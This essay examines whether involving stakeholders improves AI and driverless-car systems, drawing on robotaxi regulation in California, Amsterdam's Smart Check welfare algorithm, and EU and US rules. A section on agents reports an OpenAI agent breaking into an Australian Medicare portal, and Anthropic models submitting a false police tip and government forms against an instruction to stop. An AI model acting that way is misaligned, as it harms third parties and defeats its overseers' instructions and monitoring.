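A company might get some of the benefit of participation by giving its own planners better questions. Many companies plan with product roadmaps, which set out the technologies they expect to matter and when to build them into products. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, point out that the ethical problems of widespread technology call for planning that also considers human values. Their alternative to roadmaps uses questions from moral philosophy, like those Spiekermann helped write into IEEE 7000.

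In her dissertation, Bednar concludes that ethical perspectives made participants think more creatively about values and helped them see how a product could harm various groups if many people used it. She takes this as a reason to use several ethical theories together instead of choosing one.

Participants then largely ignored the objections they had written themselves and stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed. Bednar calls this a bias in favour of innovation. It adds to the doubt about whether collecting values changes a system. A planning team at a taxi company could list the blind pedestrian's loss of independence and later approve the silent car anyway, without anyone hiding or misunderstanding the problem. If people discount their own criticisms this readily, they may also discount those of a stranger in a workshop, although she can protest if she is still present.

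This research tests the questions people are asked to consider, but not whether it matters who answers them. A design team could go through all the questions without any affected people present. A fairly cheap experiment could show whether affected people would have added anything. Researchers would put the same questions to engineers and to blind pedestrians, have independent judges remove wishes based on factual mistakes, and count the reasons that only the pedestrians gave.

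### Accepting a machine and controlling it

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies of how to reduce this reluctance. Participants made forecasts, with money at stake, and chose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

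Participants also performed better, because the algorithm made better forecasts than they did and the chance to adjust it persuaded more of them to use it. This finding is useful to an employer with a good algorithm, but it is also a reason for caution when measuring control, because a very small power to intervene made people much more willing to rely on the machine.

A hospital program might predict how long patients will stay and let nurses change each prediction by up to one day. Suppose it predicts three days for a man whose nurse knows that he lives alone and cannot go home for ten. She can raise the prediction only to four. She may like the program better because she could correct it, but the forecast is still six days too short, and the hospital will give his bed to someone else.

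Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who used an algorithm, not people who helped design one, so we can only guess that their result applies to co-creation. The guess is plausible and fits He and King's finding that participation affects attitudes more than productivity. Participation can raise acceptance because participants' reasons lead to a better system, or because participants feel that the system is partly theirs, even if the engineers changed nothing. A questionnaire about trust would produce the same results in both cases, so researchers who report only that participants found a system fairer, as the food charity's participants did, cannot tell which explanation is right.

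Acceptance could even reduce control. A supervisor who trusts a car because her colleagues helped to design it may watch it less closely and so intervene later when it makes a mistake. Conversely, residents who can suspend a taxi service after any incident might have a great deal of control over it and still thoroughly distrust the company. Their panel would look like a failure in a survey of acceptance.

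None of the comparisons in software or environmental policy measured whether humans could direct or correct a system once it was running. The two closest AI comparisons, one between Anthropic's two language models and one between Montréal's two image generators, also did not test whether anyone could notice a fault and have it corrected.

### A trial that would settle more of the question

A better trial would have many teams build the same system and would assign them at random to different ways of working. A simulator makes this affordable. Each team could receive a simulated driverless taxi that already steers and brakes well, and spend three months deciding how it should treat people in the street, when it should call a remote supervisor, and how the company should handle complaints. All teams would have the same total budget, divided among four groups:

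| Group | People from outside the team | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | None; the money pays for extra testing | The engineers |
| Certifier | An independent inspector | The engineers, but the inspector can refuse release |
| Advice | Stakeholders at design and evaluation meetings | The engineers, after listening |
| Authority | Stakeholders at the same meetings | The stakeholders must approve the requirements and the release |

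The first two groups would show what else the money could have bought, including the strict certification that Cummings prefers. Comparing the advice and authority groups would isolate the effect of power, since the same kinds of people would attend the same meetings in both. Half the teams in each of these two groups would have domain experts as stakeholders, such as traffic officers, and the other half would have affected people, such as blind pedestrians, so the researchers could find out what each kind of participant helps with.

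To measure tracking, researchers would show each taxi pairs of scenes that differ in one morally relevant fact. For example, a police officer raises a hand to stop traffic in one scene and to greet a colleague in the other. A taxi gets this pair right only if it stops in the first scene and drives on in the second. Its tracking score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Traffic officers, pedestrians and others who had worked with none of the teams would have to write the scenes. If the trial's participants wrote them, the teams that had listened most closely would be tested on scenes they had already seen.

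The reasons should also change during the trial. Some weeks after release, the simulated town council could close a street to taxis while children leave school, and the researchers would record how long each company took to make its cars comply with the closure. A design that suited everybody on the first day might do badly on this test if nobody had kept the power to revise it.

The researchers would need to test correction separately. They could plant ten faults in every finished system, such as an update that makes the car too quiet for its speed. They would count how often a remote supervisor intervenes when necessary and when not, the two rates that Verhagen and colleagues proposed for their firefighting robot. They would also have members of the public report faults from the street, and would count how many the company repaired within a month. This second count measures distal updating,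 and authority should affect it most if Calvert is right.

To check tracing, interviewers would ask each team member separately who is responsible for a particular decision. They would then ask the person named to say whether they accept that responsibility and to predict what the taxi will do in twenty new scenes. If members of the authority teams named different people, or named the stakeholder panel, participation would have blurred responsibility, even if the taxi drove well.

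The trial should also measure acceptance, as a separate result. Researchers should ask people who had no part in the design whether they accept the system, as well as the participants, whose goodwill may come from having taken part. They could also tell half of the remote supervisors how the team had designed their taxi and tell the other half nothing. Both halves would supervise identical taxis, so any difference in trust would come from what they were told. If the informed supervisors trusted the taxi more and caught fewer planted faults, knowing about the participation would have weakened their control.

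The trial would have to be large, because the number that counts is the number of teams. Fifty residents who advise one team still produce one taxi. Suppose that tracking scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that a difference of 10 points would be worth knowing about. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

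2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 10² ≈ 35.3,

or 36 teams. Four groups make 144 teams. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many, and an effect as modest as those in the environmental research might well be that small. The researchers would also need to name their main comparison in advance, since with four groups and several outcomes something is likely to look significant by chance.

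If the advice and authority groups did equally well and both beat the engineers, developers would need stakeholders' information but could still make the decisions themselves. If only the authority group did better, consulting stakeholders would be much less effective than giving them power over decisions. The case for Calvert's principle would be weakest if the certifier's teams matched the authority group on every measure of control, because one inspector is much easier to organise than a panel.

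A simulator cannot reproduce a company that is losing money and wants to ignore its panel. To study panels under that pressure, a city could introduce resident panels with real authority district by district, in random order, and compare districts that have a panel with those still waiting. Each panel could control local matters such as speed, stopping places and how loud the cars are at night. But the whole fleet normally runs the same software, so when one district's panel finds a fault in how the cars respond to police, every district gets the repair. The comparison would then show no difference between the districts, even though the panel had made all of them safer.

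## What happened with systems in use

No city has assigned resident panels to districts at random, so the evidence from systems in use comes from cases where outsiders complained, gave advice or had no contact with the developer, and where later events were recorded. These cases can show whether a system changed, but the reason is harder to establish, because a firefighter's complaint, a newspaper story, a new law and an accident may all add pressure for the same change within a few months.

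### San Francisco's objections

In 2022 and 2023, driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise repeatedly stopped in San Francisco's streets, sometimes in the way of fire engines. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority wrote to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, and urged it to reject Waymo's application to operate commercially throughout the city. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a briefing for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, summarises the letter. The authority reported that people had called 911 about erratic driving and about cars that blocked a lane for anything from a few minutes to several hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night and many witnesses would not think to call. The reported failures were concentrated downtown, on transit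 and cycle routes, and on the 12% of streets with more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes.

Waymo's computers presumably recorded every stop, but the city could add how a stop affected other people, such as a fire crew stuck behind the car. This is modest evidence that outsiders detect faults that insiders miss, or at least judge the seriousness of faults differently.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which had the power to decide, let Cruise and Waymo charge fares across San Francisco at all hours, although the city's fire chief had publicly opposed the expansion. Two accidents then led to more restrictions on the cars than months of complaints had. About a week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.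 In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Within weeks the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

### From complaints to commands

The complaints had more influence on legislation. The Assembly Committee on Transportation called incidents of stranded vehicles "the driving force behind" Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024. In a statement published by Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), the San Francisco Fire Department thanked the bill's author for "critical first steps".

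The bill became weaker as it went through the legislature. Under an earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), police would have cited the manufacturer for a car's traffic violation. The final text only lets an officer issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours.

California's DMV adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Under these rules, a local emergency official can send a company an electronic message marking an area as closed. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the cars must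 stay out until the incident is over, and a company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Several groups now have some formal power over a driverless taxi in California, or soon will:

| Who | What they can do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency officials | Order a company's whole fleet out of an area | July 2026 |
| Dispatchers, and responders near a car | Reach a remote worker within 30 seconds | July 2026 |
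| Police officers | Issue a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the DMV | 2026 |
| The DMV | Limit a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions | 2026 |
| City and county lawyers | Sue a company that breaks certain emergency rules | July 2028 |
| Residents and pedestrians | Call 911, complain, or comment on draft rules | No new power |

The rule on orders to leave an area is one of the clearest cases of outsiders gaining control over an autonomous system. Before July 2026, a fire chief's reason for keeping a street clear affected the cars only if their software recognised the scene or the company chose to help. Now the company must act on that reason when the chief states it, as the tracking condition requires. The telephone rule helps with tracing, because the person who answers must know the car's situation. Both rules are also examples of distal updating, because legislators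 and regulators changed how the cars and their remote staff must behave.

But the new powers went to domain experts. A wheelchair user who finds a driverless taxi blocking a ramp has no phone line that the company must answer within 30 seconds.

### What an order cannot do

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so an order can keep most cars away from a fire that burns for hours but may come too late to stop the first car from reaching the hoses. An order also doesn't help when a car cannot move. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*).

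A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused the same problem on a much larger scale. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

Waymo already had a phone line for emergency services that night, and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association says the industry has trained responders and talks with them daily. This contact may well have prevented other incidents that nobody recorded, but it was voluntary and failed when the city needed it most. The new 30-second rule would have made the long wait a violation, but the company can comply only if it employs enough people to answer calls.

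Staffing therefore became the next dispute. According to the committee, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although some of those cars would have been parked. A new bill, SB 1246, would at first have required one remote worker for every five cars. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise automated vehicles best when they watch five to seven at a time. Supervisors watching only three tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene unnecessarily, so adding staff can worsen control as well as improve it.

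A labour union, SEIU California, sponsored the bill. The union had more than one reason to want a staffing ratio, since it would also create jobs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* lists labour and consumer organisations and first responders' associations among the bill's supporters, and driverless-car companies among its opponents. Cities complained instead that companies had no duty to send anybody to the scene when a car caused an obstruction (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

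The cities got more of what they wanted than the union did. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the bill became law on 30 September 2026. It requires companies to send technicians immediately when an emergency official asks, and to tell cities immediately about fleet-wide failures. The official summary no longer mentions a staffing ratio, only a requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports penalties for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes. But the law does not apply until July 2028, more than five years after San Francisco's letter.

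### Whether anyone has used the new powers

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published reports of an official ordering driverless cars out of an area. Officials may have done so without press coverage, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the power is useless.

Complaints continued in the summer. KFBK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported in July that the federal road safety regulator had told companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month. Two days later, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that responders were still concerned about blocked routes and delays. In September, San Diego's city council asked for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

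Most of this happened too soon after 1 July to show whether the rules work, and a growing fleet can cause more incidents even if each car behaves better. A fairer test would compare blocked emergency responses per million miles before and after that date. Companies must now report their mileage and every immobilised vehicle to the DMV, so someone could soon make a rough comparison.

Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but the 2026 regulations allow narrower limits, for instance by type of road. Its order of 17 November barring Waymo from the state's freeways appears to be such a limit. The department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction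 zones on Highway 101. The regulator could act on a fault in one setting without ending a service that many people use. Whether any road worker had complained is unclear, so the order is better evidence for the value of a regulator with suitable powers than for the value of broad participation.

### What the complaints caused

The complaints seem to have influenced AB 1777. Its telephone line, voice link to the car and way to close an area all address problems that firefighters and dispatchers had reported. None of these would have done much for the pedestrian under the Cruise car. If the accident alone had produced the law, legislators would more likely have written rules about detecting people beneath a vehicle. The accident and the publicity about stranded cars may still have helped the bill pass, and companies have to comply only because it became law.

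Outsiders also weakened the rules. The California DMV invited comments three times between April 2025 and February 2026, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the changes that followed. Some commenters objected that the draft duty to clear an area went further than AB 1777, so the department narrowed it to match the law. It also dropped a requirement that makers of heavy vehicles list every local road they would use, because commenters called it burdensome, and it changed its definition of a remote assistant after comments from the industry.

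Some of these changes were probably sensible, since a list of every road would soon be out of date. But companies are stakeholders too, and they have the resources to respond to three rounds of detailed proposals. So a process open to everyone may reduce outsiders' control over the cars as well as increase it.

### Amsterdam consults before it tests

San Francisco's firefighters had to react to cars that were already on the road, whereas Amsterdam consulted representatives of the people affected before it used its system on them.

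In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who did the first screening, but it was much less autonomous than a driverless car because people still carried out the investigations and decided on the benefits.

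The program gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as total assets and earlier applications. It had learned how to weigh them from 3,400 past investigations. In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

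openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's own account, lists the council's reasons. Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory. Processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities the program would find; the council's letter put fraudulent applications at only about 3%. The council also objected to the city's use of algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

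The city removed some variables, including age, and continued the project. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. The Participation Council took no further part.

### Who suffers from the mistakes

Tests in May 2022 found that the first model was biased against migrants, even though it did not use nationality. The journalists at Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, obtained the results and published their analysis. Their figures for the original model correspond to the following numbers for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

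| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for investigation (177 against 137), but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A city generally cannot equalise both measures when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation. Amsterdam chose to equalise the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

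This was a decision about values, the kind that affected people might reasonably expect to make or at least discuss. The council had objected to the whole project, and a body that wants a system stopped is in an awkward position if it is then asked which version would be fairest.

The city then reduced the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the change widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and nobody at the city was checking for that.

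### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance of finding a real problem.

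According to the more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version deserves more weight because it published its data and calculations, although the city supplied the numbers and could not reproduce all of its earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

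In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project. The elected city council, which had first heard of it in the month the pilot was due to begin, agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council certainly caused one change, the removal of variables, which the city and the journalists both credit to it. It also warned of discrimination when three other reviewers were satisfied, which supports the premise that outsiders notice faults that insiders miss. That support is limited, because the council did not predict which groups the model would treat unfairly, and a body that distrusted the plan from the start would have been right about any failure.

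It is much harder to credit the council with the decision to stop, which came 20 months after its advice. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also recommended ending the project that month. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a similar system helped produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and journalists had asked for Smart Check's records before the pilot began. The council's objections may have made Groot Wassink expect criticism, but the test results and the political risk are enough to explain the decision.

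The consultation improved the design a little, but the council remained opposed to the project.

If the Participation Council had held a veto, the project would have ended in March 2022, before the city used Smart Check on live applications. But the city would probably not have completed its comparison of the program with its own caseworkers, which found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the project ended, the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, told journalists that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. The council ceased to exist in 2024, so benefit recipients lost their formal adviser around the time the city returned to the old method.

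### Agents on other people's websites

People affected by an AI agent may not know that it exists. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Some of the delay may have arisen on the Australian side, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) refers to emails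 and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about the case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

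A firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking the way can see whose car it is and, since July, can speak to someone responsible for it. The Philadelphia police received what looked like another message from the public, so they had no reason to think Anthropic was involved and could not complain to it. A complaints line would not have been enough in either case. The developer would first have had to notice what its agent had done and tell the people affected, or the agent would have had to identify itself and give them a contact.

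Neither incident shows that the companies would have prevented the harm by consulting these agencies beforehand. The test picked its webpages at random, so nobody could have invited the Philadelphia police to help design it. A representative of website owners in general might have asked that agents never submit forms on live sites. But in a separate incident that Anderson describes, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website despite an instruction to stop before doing so. The developers already knew why the model should stop, and a longer list of stakeholders' values would not have made it follow the instruction.

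Anthropic also took the most direct corrective step itself, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations after investigating what its models had done. The affected agencies' anger and the publicity may have added pressure, but both came after the company had found the problem, and the agencies did not help decide what to change.

Outside experts are better placed to find problems when a developer gives them access. In October 2026, an outside evaluation by the research group METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and the company has since extended that monitoring. Government agencies whose websites an agent might visit cannot all have this access, but they could have a right to be notified promptly. SB 1246 will give California's cities that right for failures that affect a whole robotaxi fleet. A similar duty for agents would have let the Australian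 government check its other systems in June, provided that OpenAI had noticed the breach by then.

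## What laws and guidance ask for, and what developers do

California law now requires driverless taxi companies to comply when emergency officials order their vehicles out of an area. Few other laws give outsiders that kind of power. European and American rules on AI mostly encourage consultation. Even when they require an organisation to study a system's effects on people, they seldom require it to consult them.

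### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as software that decides who gets welfare benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of a few other systems, including those for credit scoring. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it and how people can complain.

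The article does not require a deployer to talk to the groups it describes. That idea appears only in the Act's preamble. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* states that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring most deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the requirement was dropped during negotiations.

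The EU's older data protection law is firmer on consultation than the AI Act. An organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Many AI systems will need both this assessment and the AI Act's Article 27 assessment, so views gathered for the first may also inform the second. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to the Article 27 assessment. It asked the European Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in.

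Article 27 also applies late, usually after someone else has finished designing the system. The Act covers participation in design in Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

| Provision | What it means for stakeholders | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work | Yes |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers must assess the effects on people's rights | Yes |
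| Recital 96 | Those deployers could involve affected groups in the assessment | No |
| Article 95 | Codes of conduct can promote stakeholders' participation in design | No |

Under Calvert's principle, stakeholders should be involved in both design and evaluation, but the Act does not require their involvement in either. The binding duty towards workers reaches only the "informing" level of Arnstein's ladder of participation.

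The binding duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, policing and welfare. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

Even then, Article 27 will not cover driverless taxis or armed drones, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate safety rules and excludes purely military systems. Article 27 would probably cover a program like Amsterdam's Smart Check. But Amsterdam did more than the article requires when it presented its plan to the Participation Council, and the article would not have required the city to follow the council's advice.

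### American federal agencies

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights, and to take the feedback into account. Agencies could do this through public hearings, requests for written comments, usability tests or talks with unions, among other methods. If an agency concluded from the feedback that the AI would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use it.

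Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. On 3 April 2025 the new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, so the duty applied for only about four months, too short to judge what it could achieve.

M-25-21 still requires agencies to seek feedback on "high-impact" AI from end users and the public where appropriate, but it drops the specific duty to consult affected communities. The change matters to people such as welfare applicants, who are not end users because they don't use the software that assesses them. An agency can also consult "the public" without reaching anyone who has applied for welfare.

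Agencies must still let people appeal decisions in which such AI played a part. An appeal may do more to correct mistakes than a hearing held before the system starts, because somebody has to look at the case. Under both memoranda, the agency keeps the final decision.

A proposal in Congress would give outsiders much better access. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, so it could act on the evaluators' findings. METR's researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring with the company's cooperation, whereas these evaluators would have legal authority.

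The evaluators would be experts, and the people a system might harm would have no similar place inside the company. But the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an organisation might have a claim if an agent broke into its website. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Five benefits that guidance promises

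Developers can also consult a large body of voluntary guidance on "responsible AI", much of which recommends involving stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this advice with commercial practice. It covers 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and the White House's science office. It excludes guidance by private companies because their interests might have made the comparison less clear.

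They sorted the reasons for involving stakeholders into five expected benefits. After studying what developers do, they estimated how much current practice contributes to each.

| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, but limited in scope |
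| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Greater public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low and limited in scope |

The five benefits cover all three outcomes that people tend to confuse: acceptance, better design and human control. Trust is a form of acceptance, while knowledge of the setting and its risks should improve the design. Decision power and scrutiny are most relevant to control, since outsiders who can monitor a system after its release may be able to get it corrected. Almost all the organisations wanted to shift power, but only about half mentioned scrutiny.

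The documents are evidence of what these organisations hope participation will achieve, but they do not show that it does. The estimates in the last column are the researchers' judgements, based on a survey and interviews.

### Whom developers involve

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most of the survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, so that people would report what had happened rather than what they approved of.

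Among outsiders, respondents most often involved typical end users (58%), followed by domain experts (23%). Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% expected their system to affect such people. For the general public, the figures were 4% and 28%.

Most developers in the survey who expected their systems to affect non-users or the public did not involve them. Going by the published percentages, developers expected 42 of the 130 systems to affect non-users and involved non-users in six of those, compared with eight of the other 88. They expected 37 systems to affect the public and involved the public in three of those, compared with two of the other 93. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either case and concluded that involvement did not depend on whether a system affected someone. With so few cases, however, the survey could easily have missed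 a real difference.

When asked who decided which outsiders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% named senior executives and 35% named the company's lawyers. Only 14% named a person responsible for ethics.

### Customers, compliance and the reasons for asking

Respondents most often said they involved stakeholders to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%), or meet customers' expectations (41%). Far fewer wanted to increase public trust (14%) or give affected people influence (11%), and those who chose these reasons ranked them low.

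Kallina and colleagues conclude that developers involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons. This conclusion depends partly on how they sorted the answers. They counted understanding people's needs as a commercial reason, but a developer might want to understand a patient's needs for the patient's sake. The interviews still support their conclusion, since nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to satisfy clients or find a market.

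Legal compliance was a reason for 28%, who ranked it second on average. Companies therefore do consider the law, but they may respond mostly by involving lawyers. In regulated industries, 59% of respondents had involved their company's legal or compliance team, compared with 29% elsewhere. Affected non-users also took part more often in regulated industries (17% compared with 5%), but this difference was small enough to be due to chance, given that Kallina and colleagues made 15 such comparisons. A company could likewise meet a duty like the one in Article 27 by asking its lawyers which groups the system might harm.

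### At what stage people take part

The usual methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), both of which require something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that outsiders were mostly involved late. None had worked out a system's objective with its intended users or with affected people. Management or a client normally set the objective, and three interviewees had used outsiders' views to check it afterwards.

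Involving stakeholders late can still help. For example, a company can add a loudspeaker to a nearly finished driverless taxi after a blind pedestrian has tried it out. But by then it is too late for her to ask whether the company should run driverless taxis on her street, and changing the car's basic design would be expensive.

Nearly half the interviewees said it was hard to get their companies to act on what stakeholders had told them. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about the harm to the company's reputation. This is direct but anecdotal evidence against the premise that designers who learn affected people's reasons will make the system respond to those reasons.

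The survey has clear limits. Of the respondents, 84% lived in Europe and 82% were men, and most came from a website that pays people to take part in research. About 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. Kallina and colleagues expect actual practice to be worse than the survey suggests, because people interested in stakeholder involvement were more likely to answer. That is plausible, but junior programmers may not know whom colleagues consulted before a project began, which would make early involvement look rarer than it is. The survey covered many kinds of AI and did not measure how well humans could control the systems.

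### Projects that call themselves participatory

Academic researchers have fewer commercial pressures, and some set out to give participants influence. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research articles that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They recorded what participants could influence:

- all 80 projects let them shape the user interface, for example how the system explained its results;
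- 8 let them contribute to the model itself, such as which information it used or where it set the threshold for a decision;
- 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose;
- none let them decide against using AI.

The search partly explains the last result, because a team that participants had persuaded to abandon AI would probably not have published an article about designing an AI system. It is harder to attribute the other figures to the search, because it favoured projects whose teams were proud of involving participants.

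Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Only three of the 80 projects involved community members from beginning to end. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Some projects used stand-ins, such as teachers playing children in the design of a robot and actors playing patients for a health counselling program. Stand-ins can help test a conversation, but an actor does not know what a real patient would object to.

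Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written these articles. They had often wanted to do more, but cited practical difficulties such as short deadlines and lack of money. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI. Most of the work informed or consulted participants without sharing or delegating control. The review also found that many papers made it hard to tell how much power participants had. This unclear reporting limits both reviews, since a researcher who reads that a team "worked with" nurses cannot tell whether the nurses could overrule the team. The two reviews appeared at the same conference and studied the same young field, so they may have counted some of the same projects.

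Neither review shows that the 80 or so systems were badly designed. Asking nurses only about the interface may still improve it and help them notice errors. But Calvert's principle concerns people who are not operating the system, and a better interface does little to help them because they never see it.

### Inside commercial AI companies

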